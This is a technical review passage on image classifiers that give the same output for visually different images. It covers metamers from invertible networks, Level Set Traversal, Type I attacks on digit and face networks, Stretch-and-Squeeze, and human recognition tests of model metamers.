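At $\tau = 0$ this is the representation image, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the metamer. In the two-number example, the path runs from $(2, 0)$ through $(1.75,\, 0.5)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the logit is 2 at every point. The path through pixel space is curved even though the path through the nuisance variables is straight.

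In the published sequences, the starting digit gradually changes into one of another class while its logits stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they could turn virtually any digit into any class. They then trained the same architecture with extra terms that discouraged the nuisance variables from carrying class information. The interpolations now changed the style of a digit but not its identity, and the test error was almost the same, at 0.38 per cent. The collisions therefore depend on how training distributes the information between logits and nuisance variables, not on the invertible architecture alone.

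On ImageNet, the metamers again look like the photographs that supplied the nuisance variables. The paper's opening example shows an ordinary validation photograph beside pictures that look like other classes, and the network gives all of them the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. This match follows from the algebra, so it needs no statistical evidence. The evidence for how the metamers look is almost entirely printed pictures. One batch was sampled randomly, which gives some protection against favourable selection, but the researchers judged the pictures themselves and report neither a test with observers nor a measured distance between the metamers and the photographs they are said to resemble.

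### One inverse pass against thousands of gradient steps

Running a coupling block backwards takes about as much computation as running it forwards, because both directions compute the same function $t$. Metameric sampling needs one forward pass for each of the two images and one inverse pass, so it takes about as much computation as classifying three photographs. The search that matched logits in a ResNet-152 took 3,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and found only an approximate match. It could also have failed for some pairs, whereas the inverse always exists.

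However, metameric sampling works only on a network designed and trained to be invertible, while gradient descent works on almost any existing classifier.

In practice, the match is exact only for the unrounded image, and a saved copy matches only approximately. When Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon ran ImageNet photographs forwards and then backwards through i-RevNet, the result differed from the original by a relative error of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. For a photograph whose root mean square pixel value is 130 on a scale of 0 to 255, this is an error of about 0.0004 grey levels. Rounding the pixel values to save the picture introduces a typical error of about 0.3 levels, several hundred times as much. The saved file also cannot store pixel values below 0 or above 255, which the inverse may produce.

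### When metamers resemble real images

Metameric sampling takes the logits from one photograph and the nuisance variables from another. Jacobsen and colleagues state the condition under which the results would follow the same distribution as real images. Across real images, the logits and nuisance variables would have to be statistically independent:

$$p(z_s, z_n) = p(z_s)\,p(z_n)$$

The successful collisions show that this condition fails. If it held, metamers made from random pairs of digits would be distributed exactly like real digits, and the classifier would misclassify them no more often than real digits, about 0.4 per cent of the time. Instead, the metamers regularly showed a different digit from the one the logits indicated. The logits and the nuisance variables of real digits must therefore both carry information about the class, and they normally indicate the same one. Metameric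 sampling combines logits and nuisance variables that indicate different classes. Such combinations are very rare in the training data, even if the resulting picture looks natural.

The nuisance variables themselves are also partly arbitrary. Suppose we change the second output of the two-number network to

$$z_2' = z_1 + z_2$$

The network is still invertible, and its only logit is unchanged for every image, so the classifier behaves as before. The representation image now has outputs $(2, 2)$ and the appearance image has outputs $(-4, -3)$. Combining them gives $(2, -3)$, so $x_2 = -3 - 2 = -5$ and $x_1 = 2 - 25 = -23$. The metamer is now $(-23, -5)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. Its logit is still 2, but its second number is below one half, so the oracle labels it a goose and the collision disappears.

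Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore produce quite different metamers from the same pair of images. The metamers kept the look of the appearance image in the particular networks that the researchers trained, but taking 149,528 of the 150,528 outputs from that image does not guarantee this result.

Jacobsen and colleagues report that coloured artefacts sometimes appear in their ImageNet metamers. The unusual combinations of logits and nuisance variables or numerical errors in the inverse may cause them.

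### Inverses that blow up

On paper a coupling block always has an inverse, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Let $\delta$ be the rounding error of the forward pass and $\delta_2$ that of the inverse pass. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, bound the error in the reconstructed image $\hat{x}$ by

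$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le L^* \|\delta\| + \|\delta_2\|$$

where $L^*$, the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, is the largest factor by which the inverse can magnify a difference between two outputs. If this factor becomes extremely large, the inverse "explodes" and the network is no longer invertible in practice.

They illustrate the danger with affine blocks that multiply one value by 0.1 and add 0.123456789. Inverting each block divides by 0.1, which magnifies errors tenfold. 32-bit numbers of this size carry a rounding error of nearly $10^{-8}$, so inverting eight such blocks magnifies that error to almost 1, the size of the original value. Additive blocks do not divide, and each has a limit on how much it can magnify errors for any input, whereas affine blocks have such a limit only within a bounded range of inputs.

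The researchers found the same contrast in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested a penalty that applied both when a small change in the input caused a large change in the output and when a large change in the input caused only a small change in the output.

| Coupling blocks | Penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | no | 89.73% | 0.043 |
| Additive | yes | 89.71% | 0.0011 |
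| Affine | no | 89.07% | infinite |
| Affine | yes | 89.47% | 0.00096 |

In the affine network without the penalty, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, so the inverse magnified errors in the corresponding direction about 500 billion times. The network's accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the other networks, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed that it had stopped being invertible. The penalty fixed the problem and made training about a quarter slower.

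A network can also be stable on data like its training data and fail on other data. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible network for generating images, which others had trained on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly but produced infinite values for every image of random noise and for 25 to 39 per cent of the images in three other collections, of textures, places and ImageNet objects.

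This matters for metameric sampling, which inverts outputs that no real image produced. The closest experiment in the same paper ran affine networks backwards on random output vectors. Several of the faces generated by one of these networks contained pixels with undefined values.

The fully invertible RevNet for ImageNet has additive blocks in its first three stages and affine blocks only in its last, so it is less exposed to inversion errors than a purely affine network. Its published metamers show no sign of complete failure, but a milder error could still leave a plausible picture whose logits differ from the intended ones. Running the image forwards through the network and comparing the logits would show whether this has happened.

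### From invertible networks to ordinary ResNets

Few people use invertible classifiers, so these collisions would be of limited interest if they occurred only there. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that they also occur in non-invertible classifiers. Their most direct evidence is the logit matching on ResNet-152, but they also rely on similarities between invertible and non-invertible networks.

i-RevNet and a ResNet both separate classes gradually with depth. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon trained two simple classifiers on activations from various depths of each network, using 100 ImageNet classes, and accuracy rose steadily with depth in both. This is some reason to expect similar collisions, but two networks can separate the classes equally well while ignoring different features.

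The other similarity is in structure. A residual block, the basic unit of a ResNet, computes $x + g(x)$, much as a coupling block adds a function of one half to the other. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a proof that ResNets are themselves invertible "under mild conditions". For a single block, the condition is that $g$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so its output always changes by less than its input. If $g(x) = -x$, the constant is exactly 1, and the block can't be inverted because it turns every input into zero.

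Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. *m-RevNet* (2021) explains that the invertible version of a ResNet must be trained with a limit on how much each layer's weights can stretch their input. A standard ResNet also contains strided convolutions and pooling, which are not invertible. The proof therefore shows only that a modified ResNet can be invertible.

In a fully invertible network, the collisions occur only in the logits, because the classifier leaves out the remaining outputs. Two different images always produce different activations at every complete layer, so the claim in the paper's abstract that one can change the content of almost any image without changing the "hidden activations" does not hold for those layers. An ordinary ResNet can lose information in its hidden layers too, so collisions in invertible networks don't show how early collisions arise in ordinary ones.

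Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, applied invertible networks to existing classifiers without retraining them. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a short vector (128 numbers in most of their experiments) and reconstructs the picture from it. They then trained an invertible network that uses the classifier's representation of the picture to convert this vector into variables for whatever the representation leaves out. Training pushes those variables to be independent of the representation. To see what a classifier ignores, they kept its representation of a picture, sampled the other variables at random, and ran the process backwards to produce a new picture.

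They used it on several ordinary networks. In FaceNet, a face recognition network, the pose of the redrawn faces varied increasingly at deeper layers, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they started from patches of pure texture, and the redrawn pictures consistently showed whole objects of the corresponding class. The network evidently represents some textures in its last hidden layer much as it represents the objects that have them.

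One of their experiments closely resembles metameric sampling but has the opposite outcome. They made a barely visible change to a photograph of a Siamese cat, and a ResNet-101 then labelled it "mountain lion". They redrew the picture from the representation of the altered photograph and the remaining variables of the original. For deep layers, the content of the redrawn picture shifted towards the mountain lion. In the fully invertible RevNet, by contrast, the picture kept the class of the image that supplied the nuisance variables.

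The most likely explanation is the way Rombach and colleagues trained the variables. Because the variables had to be independent of the representation, they could carry little of the information about the animal's class that the representation already contained, and the autoencoder had learned to draw only natural pictures. The researchers deliberately kept the method from producing adversarial images. Nothing forces a redrawn picture to have exactly the representation it started from, so the match is only approximate. Metameric sampling gives an exact match but does not guarantee a natural picture.

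### Later invertible classifiers

Later work has narrowed the gap in accuracy. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained an invertible ImageNet network that reuses the discrete cosine transform of the fully invertible RevNet. With predictions averaged over ten crops of each validation photograph, its best version classified 76.27 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 77.40 per cent for a ResNet-50. The invertible network needed about twice as many parameters and twice as much computation as the ResNet-50.

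This network has no separate logits and nuisance variables. Each class $y$ has a centre $\mu_y$ in the space of all 150,528 outputs, and the network chooses the class whose centre is nearest to the image's output $z$. At first sight every output counts. But if we expand the score of a class,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + \mu_y \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_y\|^2$$

the term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for all classes and cancels in the softmax. The class probabilities therefore depend on $z$ only through the differences between the products $\mu_y \cdot z$, which span at most 999 dimensions. One could take that part of the output from a goose, the rest from a terrier, and run the network backwards, and the probabilities would be exactly those of the goose.

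Mackowiak and colleagues tested their network against corrupted images and small adversarial perturbations instead. Fooling it was still possible, but took perturbations about twice as large as for the ResNet. Those tests don't show what its metamers would look like. One possible defence is the network's estimate of how likely the whole image is. That estimate depends on all the outputs, so the network might flag a metamer as unusual even though the class probabilities are the same.

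*ECINN* (2021) edits the output of an invertible classifier for the opposite purpose, to make counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would have changed the classifier's answer. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) does the same for pictures of galaxies, and trains the network's output vector to follow a Gaussian distribution so that an edited vector still gives a plausible picture. A counterfactual is useful only if the visible class changes along with the part of the output that decides the label. In the fully invertible RevNet with ordinary training, the visible class stayed with the nuisance variables instead.

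## Changing the image while holding only the decision or one unit fixed

Metameric sampling reproduces all 1,000 logits of the representation image, and feature matching tries to reproduce thousands of activations. Many programs use only a classifier's answer, so an image can mislead them while reproducing far less. Level Set Traversal holds the probability of one class roughly constant, the Type I attack preserves only the decision, and Stretch-and-Squeeze keeps one unit's activation close to a chosen value. All three methods let the rest of the representation change.

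### Moving sideways without losing confidence

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to "goose" for the image $x$. The images that share one value of $p$ form a *level set*. For images with 150,528 values, a level set has 150,527 dimensions wherever the gradient of $p$ is not zero.

To see which directions stay inside it, change the image by a small vector $v$:

$$p(x + v) = p(x) + \nabla p(x) \cdot v + O(\|v\|^2)$$

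If $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the middle term is zero and only the last one remains, which shrinks with the square of the step. Conversely, $p(\gamma(t))$ is constant along any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ inside the level set, so its derivative $\nabla p \cdot \gamma'(t)$ is zero and the path always runs at right angles to the gradient.

The error from the neglected term adds up over many steps. If $p$ depended only on the distance from some fixed point, and our image lay at distance 1, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the line from that point would take the image to distance $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$, slightly off the level set. Hundreds of such steps would take it far off. A practical method therefore has to correct the confidence along the way.

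### From the goose to the terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues start at the representation image $r$, the goose, and head for the appearance image $a$, the terrier. Their algorithm works with the gradient $g$ of the loss $-\log p$, which lies along the same line as the gradient of $p$ but points the opposite way. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the difference $\Delta = a - x$ between the terrier and the current image.
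2. Remove the part of $\Delta$ that lies along $g$, and move a fraction $\eta$ of what remains.
3. Take a small step against $g$, which raises the confidence in "goose".
4. Stop and return the previous image if the confidence has fallen more than $\delta$ below that of the original goose photograph.

Steps 2 and 3 together give

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right) - \text{clip}(\epsilon g, -\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

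where "clip" limits each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The paper's listing puts the minus sign inside the correction and adds the result, while its text leaves the sign out and subtracts. Either version works, but the definition from one combined with the update from the other would lower the confidence. The researchers also average the correction over successive iterations to smooth it.

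The ImageNet experiments used 400 iterations, with $\eta$ set to 0.01, $\epsilon$ to 0.002 of the pixel range (about half a grey level) and $\delta$ to 0.2. A batch of 100 images took about 102 seconds on one graphics card.

Besides the goose and the terrier, they chose photographs of a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver, and ran the algorithm on every ordered pair of the five. With an ordinary ResNet-50, each result looked almost identical to its appearance image, but the network still assigned it to the class of the representation image with high confidence.

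When that confidence is 0.99, the other 999 probabilities share the remaining 0.01, so none of the probabilities can change much. The logits can change more, because a logit far below the top one can rise or fall by several units with almost no effect on the probabilities.

### What is left of the difference

If each iteration covered 1 per cent of the remaining difference, 100 iterations would leave $0.99^{100} \approx 37$ per cent of it. In a published test on 500 images, the root mean square difference from the appearance image was 0.141 of the pixel range after 100 iterations, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so it fell to about 37 per cent each time. Evidently, removing the part along the gradient slowed the search very little, and the search went nearly straight towards the terrier.

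After 400 iterations the difference was 0.008, or about 2 grey levels. Raising $\eta$ to 0.05, which removes practically all of the original difference between the photographs, reduced it to 0.004, or about 1 grey level. This remaining difference must therefore come from the corrections that keep the network classifying the image as "goose".

The final image is the terrier photograph plus faint noise. Relative to that photograph, it is also a sensitivity error, and an ordinary attack that started from the terrier could have produced something similar. When Balasubramanian and colleagues switched the correction off, the average difference was still about 24 grey levels, which suggests that confidence dropped in many runs and they stopped early. A correction a tenth of the usual size restored the close match.

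### Straight lines and triangles

The confidence stayed close to 1 along the straight line from the goose to the result of Level Set Traversal, which was not the case for ordinary adversarial examples. For these, Balasubramanian and colleagues used targeted attacks, including feature matching, to make images of one class that a ResNet-50 assigned to another. They then measured the confidence along the straight line from each altered image to the representation image by gradually blending the two. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between.

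The researchers describe the region of high confidence as having a "star-like" substructure, with the goose at the centre and straight arms reaching towards images of every other class. The region also contains ordinary adversarial examples, but the straight lines from the goose to them leave the region, so the region as a whole is not a star around the goose. Confidence quickly collapses if one continues along an arm past its final image.

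The paper explains why a straight line can stay inside by noting that a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions. A line that crosses $n$ regions has $n$ gradients along it, and a space of about $150{,}528 - n$ dimensions is perpendicular to all of them. This shows that suitable directions exist, but not why one of them should lead so close to a chosen photograph of a terrier.

Also, high confidence in "goose" is clearly wrong only near the far end of the line. Halfway along, the picture is a double exposure of a goose and a terrier, so "goose" is a defensible answer.

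Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 representation images with five random appearance images of other classes. They measured the average confidence along the straight lines and inside the triangles formed by a representation image and two of its results. The table also covers DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and versions of both networks adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel value. The differences in the table compare each result with its appearance image.

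| Network | Root mean square difference (grey levels) | Largest change (grey levels) | SSIM | Confidence: representation image | Confidence: lines | Confidence: triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 12 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 190 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 30 | 0.973 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 209 | 0.898 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

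For the adversarially trained networks, a few pixel values changed by most of the available range, and the resulting images sometimes contained visible traces of the representation image, such as a hint of the terrier in a picture of the meerkat. The researchers inferred from the similarity measures and their own inspection that people would see the appearance image's class, but they did not test this with observers.

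The triangle averages include points on the two high-confidence sides. The researchers measured 66 evenly spaced points per triangle, which suggests a grid with 11 points to a side. If so, 21 of the 66 lie on the lines from the representation image. Without them, the average is about 0.37 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's high-confidence region is therefore mostly thin arms, while the adversarially trained network's region also fills much of the space between them.

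The adversarially trained network's results stop farther from their appearance images, which could explain part of that gap but doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the triangle average fell from 0.91 after 100 iterations to 0.56 after 400, as the results came closer to the appearance images. But after 200 iterations the average was only 0.70, compared with the adversarially trained network's final 0.83, even though the ordinary network's results were still farther from the appearance images (0.052 against 0.029).

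Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this kind of insensitivity worse. Their ResNet-50 figures support that, but their transformer figures do not clearly support it, since adversarial training lowered both the transformer's triangle average and its confidence in the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks had triangle averages of 0.79 to 0.89, against 0.86 for an ordinary network. Their resulting images differed from the appearance images by about 28 to 32 grey levels, compared with 5 for the ordinary network.

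### Drawing a new picture that keeps the old answer

In a Type I attack, as Tang and colleagues define it, the attacker deliberately searches for an invariance error by turning an image into one of another class while keeping the classifier's answer the same. The name comes from statistics, where a false positive is called a Type I error. If "3" is the class of interest, an image of an 8 that the classifier accepts as a 3 is a false positive. Tang and colleagues call attacks that cause sensitivity errors Type II.

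They trace Type I attacks to "missing" features, which the classifier ignores, and Type II attacks to "unnecessary" ones, which only the classifier uses. In their sphere example, the missing features were ten known directions. Nobody can list the missing features for photographs, so they use an image generator to search for a suitable change.

Changing pixels directly along a gradient tends to produce noise instead of a clean picture of another class, so Tang and colleagues used a *variational autoencoder*. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution of $z$, the short latent vector between encoder and decoder, close to a standard Gaussian. Their supervised version adds a classifier that predicts the label from $z$, and its gradient shows how to change $z$ to turn a 4 into a 5. They also trained a discriminator to distinguish the latent vectors of real images from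 random Gaussian ones.

With everything trained, the attack changes only $z$. It starts from the encoded original, which has the label $y$, and minimises

$$-\log q(y' \mid z) + \alpha\big(1 - D(z)\big) + \gamma \|z\| + k\,\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

The first term uses the built-in classifier $q$ to push the image towards the new class $y'$. The second uses the discriminator $D$ to keep $z$ among the latent vectors of real images, and the third keeps $z$ from growing too long. In the last term, $G(z)$ is the decoder's image, and $\ell$ measures how far the attacked network's output has moved from its original output. The weight $k$ starts low so that the image can change class, then rises to bring the network's output back.

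The original is the representation image. The decoder generates a new image of the chosen class, and no second photograph determines what that image looks like.

#### Digits and faces

In their digit experiments, Tang and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network with 128 hidden units and a test error of 2.73 per cent. They tried to turn each digit into the next one up while keeping the network's original classification. In one example a 4 became a 5, and the network still classified it as a 4 with 99.41 per cent confidence. They show several such digits but give no success rate.

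The attack on faces targeted FaceNet, which classifies two photographs as the same person if their vectors are less than 1.242 apart. It was designed to change the person's apparent gender while keeping the distance below that threshold. The target distance was 1.00, which preserves the "same person" verdict but does not closely match the vectors.

Tang and colleagues altered 1,000 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted an attempt as successful if FaceNet accepted the original and altered faces as the same person and annotators judged the altered face to be of the other gender, and hence a different person. The average success rate over thirty annotators was 69.8 per cent. This is better evidence than the published example images that most collision experiments rely on, although the annotators judged identity by apparent gender.

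A variant of the attack drops the target class. It uses an existing generator and moves $z$ away from its starting point while keeping the attacked network's decision the same. With StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, it produced detailed 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images. In six printed sequences the face changed markedly, but the FaceNet distances stayed between 0.63 and 1.05. The variant gives no control over how the face changes.

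#### Defences against small perturbations

Tang and colleagues then tried defences designed for Type II attacks. *Feature squeezing* compares the network's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. For digits, the simplified copy was smoothed and reduced to black and white. At a threshold that rejected 5.0 per cent of clean test digits, feature squeezing rejected between 72.6 and 90.2 per cent of the Type II examples, depending on the attack, but only 7.6 per cent of the Type I examples.

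They also tried *adversarial logit pairing*, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its altered version. It raised another digit network's accuracy on Type II examples to 98.5 per cent, but accuracy on Type I examples was only 14.2 per cent. The low Type I accuracy is unsurprising because the two images in a Type I pair have different true labels and should not have similar logits.

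Finally, they retrained FaceNet on altered images and tested it on held-out ones. Its accuracy on Type I examples was 11 per cent after retraining on one common small-perturbation attack and 14 per cent after retraining on another. Retraining on Type I examples raised it to 55.4 per cent.

The same retrained network also correctly classified 98.7 and 99.8 per cent of the two sets of small-perturbation examples, though it had trained on neither. This appears to conflict with the paper's conclusion that a defence against one type of attack does not work against the other. But the high scores don't show that the new network would resist an attack designed for it, because all the test images targeted the original FaceNet, and a faint pattern tuned to one set of weights may stop working after almost any retraining.

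#### Do the two attacks have different causes?

The three-feature example and the spheres show that a classifier can ignore one feature and rely wrongly on another, and that these are separate faults. It is harder to attribute a particular picture to one of them, because the definition of a Type I example covers only the pair of images, not the cause. For example, the result of Level Set Traversal meets that definition when we start from the goose, but for an ordinary ResNet-50 it is a terrier photograph with about 2 grey levels of noise.

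Most of the Type I digits kept their wrong label after feature squeezing (smoothing and reduction to black and white), so those errors didn't depend on faint noise. But the attacked network may still have responded to larger, visible details that people consider irrelevant.

The course of the attack leaves this possibility open. As a digit changed class, the network's confidence in the old label first dropped, then recovered once $k$ increased. At least some of the initial changes therefore affected features that the network does use. The later steps may have reversed those changes and left only the missing features altered, or they may have added other details that pushed the output back towards the old label. In the second case, the picture would exploit both faults. Tang and colleagues show that defences against faint noise miss their examples, but they do not show that every Type I error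 comes from missing features.

### Stretching the representation around one unit

Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, uses neither an appearance image nor gradients. It starts from a reference image $r$, a unit $u$ and an earlier stage $k$ of the network, which can also be the pixels themselves. It then looks for images $x$ that do well on two goals at once:

$$\text{maximise } \|F_k(x) - F_k(r)\|, \qquad \text{minimise } |u(x) - u(r)|$$

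The first goal "stretches" the representation at stage $k$, and the second "squeezes" the change in the unit's activation.

A fixed generator produces each candidate picture from a code of 4,096 numbers. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposes 50 codes, and the network processes the resulting pictures. The algorithm ranks first the pictures that no other picture beats on one goal without doing worse on the other (the "Pareto front"), and breaks ties in favour of the picture whose unit activation is closer to the reference value. It uses the best 30 per cent to propose the next round's codes. A search starts from random codes and runs for up to 500 rounds, which takes about two minutes.

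The main experiments used ResNet-50s with ordinary and adversarial training, and units from the final layer. The activation of such a unit is the logit of one class, for example "cup". Keeping it high does not guarantee that the classifier assigns that label, because another class may have a higher logit. In most of the early tests, the reference was a synthetic image that a separate search had optimised to activate the unit strongly.

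Stretching at the pixels, run ten times for each of 77 classes in the adversarially trained network, lowered the unit's activation by 34 per cent on average. Many of the resulting activations were still comparable to the highest from any of the roughly 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. The average pixel distance from the reference was 271, or a root mean square difference of about 178 grey levels. Two photographs of the same ImageNet class differ by about 94 grey levels on the same measure.

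An image can be this far from the reference and still show the same object. Increasing the distance in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast, which can alter every pixel value without changing the object. Increasing it at a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, while increasing it at a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. Both goals were necessary. When the researchers only preserved the activation, the pictures ended up no farther from the reference than the random starting pictures, and when they only increased the distance, the activation stayed far below the reference value.

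#### Which results people could recognise

To test whether the pictures still showed the original class, the researchers made new ones from natural photographs in 12 categories and recruited 25 people online. Each participant saw 540 pictures, including some unaltered photographs and synthetic exciting images. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then chose one of the 12 categories.

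People recognised pictures from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one. They recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures best when the stretching was done at the pixels, and less well when it was done at deeper layers. For the ordinary network, pictures from the deep layer were the easiest to recognise.

When other networks classified the same pictures, the pattern for the ordinary ResNet-50 was much the same. Adversarially trained networks recognised 22 per cent of its pictures with stretching at the pixels, 26 per cent at the middle layer and 64 per cent at the deep layer. For pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figures were 94, 86 and 89 per cent.

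These percentages do not measure how often collisions occur. If people recognise a stretched cup as a cup, the true label has not changed and the network's response is correct. If they can't recognise it, the image may show a different object or no object, and a choice among 12 categories cannot distinguish these cases. Unlike the Type I attack, Stretch-and-Squeeze does not try to produce a picture of another class, so a low recognition rate shows only that the unit responds strongly to pictures that people cannot identify as members of its class.

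The trends also vary with the network and its training. For a ResNet-50 trained against image changes with a limit on the change to each pixel value, instead of on the total squared change, recognition by similarly trained observers stayed high or rose with depth. For two vision transformers, one of them CLIP's image encoder with an added classifier, stretching at the pixels gave pictures that were hard for other networks to recognise. Stretching at the middle and deep layers gave more recognisable pictures, with little difference between those layers.

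The researchers also compared their pictures with layer-matched metamers made by the method of Feather and colleagues. For the ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary observer networks recognised 31 per cent of the deep-layer metamers and 78 per cent of the stretched pictures, while adversarially trained observers recognised 12 and 64 per cent. But the paper reports an average distance of 357 between those metamers and their references in that layer, not much below the 385 between two photographs of the same class. The match seems to have been poor, so we can learn little from this comparison about what an exact deep-layer match would look like.

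### How much each method asks for

| Method | What stays the same | Gradients of the attacked network | Image generator | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level Set Traversal | one class probability, to within 0.2 | needed | not needed | a chosen appearance image, with faint noise or, after adversarial training, sometimes visible traces |
| Type I attack | the predicted class, or the verdict "same person" | needed | needed | a newly drawn digit or face, usually of a chosen class |
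| Stretch-and-Squeeze | one unit's activation, approximately | not needed | needed | a newly drawn picture that may or may not show the original class |

Stretch-and-Squeeze does not need gradients, so it can be used where an experimenter can only show pictures and record responses, as with neurons in an animal's brain. To simulate such an experiment, the researchers measured distances with only 100 of the 200,704 units in a middle layer, and still found similar kinds of change.

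But a generator limits a search to the pictures it can produce. The stretched pictures lacked the fine, high-frequency patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise an image for an ordinary network, and the paper attributes this to the generator. Level Set Traversal changes the pixels directly, so it can use these patterns to keep the confidence high. A search through a generator could therefore miss the nearly perfect image of a terrier that the same ResNet-50 labels "goose".

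## Whether people still recognise the matched image, and what adversarial training changes

A matched image is an error only if people give it a different label from the network. The researchers who made the images usually judged this by eye. There is little reason to doubt their judgement when no pixel value changes by more than 10 levels, because a photograph of a terrier with faint grain still shows a terrier. Their judgement is less certain when the search can change the picture freely. The largest tests with human observers come from neuroscience, but the searches in those studies started from random noise instead of a second photograph.

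### Matching a photograph from noise

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model metamer, a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at one stage of a network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reported larger experiments.

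If a network ignores only what human vision ignores, any image with the same activations as a cat photograph (a metamer of it) should also look like a cat to people. Metamers that people cannot recognise are therefore evidence that the network ignores something human vision uses. Recognisable metamers prove little. A network that merely copied its input would have them too, because the only image to match a photograph's activations would be the photograph itself.

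For images, the search starts from mid-grey noise with a standard deviation of about 13 grey levels. With $r$ as the photograph and $F_k$ as the activations at stage $k$, it minimises

$$\frac{\|F_k(x) - F_k(r)\|}{\|F_k(r)\|}$$

over 24,000 steps of gradient descent. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the longest permitted step is 1 unit at first and halves every 3,000 steps. The steps could add up to almost 6,000 units, but no two images of 224 by 224 pixels are more than 388 units apart. In practice, therefore, only the activations constrain the result.

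Noise leaves many units in ReLU layers at zero, where the gradient is also zero, so the search cannot use the gradient to switch them on. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the derivative of the matched layer's ReLU as 1 everywhere.

A metamer was kept only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the photograph's better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category. The correlation between the two sets of activations was typically close to 1.

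### What people recognised

The test used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as "cat", "truck" and "keyboard". Participants saw a photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent accuracy. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified 88.8 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. Each participant saw only one version of each picture, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having just seen its original.

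Twelve online experiments with images began with 417 people. The analysis included the 270 who passed a short qualifying test, went on to the main experiment and answered at least 15 of 16 very easy control trials correctly. The preprint *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2022) lists the five networks in the first experiment as CORnet-S, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and AlexNet. Metamers from the early stages of most networks resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. People recognised metamers from later stages less often, and by the final stages their accuracy was near chance, although each network still classified its own metamers as well as it classified photographs.

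| Networks | Participants | Recognition of metamers from the last stages |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard ImageNet networks | 22 | near chance |
| Five networks pretrained on larger data sets | 21 | near chance |
| Three self-supervised ResNet-50s | 21 | close to chance |
| A self-supervised version of AlexNet | 23 | close to chance |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet trained on stylised images | 21 | no better than with ordinary training |
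| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 20 | better than with ordinary training, but below photographs |
| AlexNet with adversarial training | 20 | better than with ordinary training, but below photographs |

The table rules out several simple explanations for why people fail to recognise late metamers. Class labels are not the cause, because the late metamers of self-supervised networks were just as hard to recognise. These networks learn without labels, by giving similar representations to different crops or versions of one picture. A preference for texture over shape is not the cause either, because training on stylised images, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not help. Imperfect matching also does not explain the results, because small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised.

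Feather and colleagues also found the decline in two speech networks, using a test in which listeners chose among 793 words. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* has since applied the method to networks that process graphs.

### An unrecognisable picture is not a picture of something else

Many late-stage metamers of a cat look like noise. They are not collisions, because people don't recognise them as another class, such as a dog. They show that the network labels images as a cat even when people see no object in them, but not that it labels a picture of a terrier as a goose.

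Participants had to pick one of 16 icons even when they saw no object, which hides this difference, but their mistakes are more informative. Feather and colleagues repeatedly split the participants in half and compared which categories each half chose for each kind of picture. If metamers of cats had looked like dogs, both halves would often have chosen the dog. For the late stages, the researchers found no reliable pattern in the answers, as one would expect if people were guessing.

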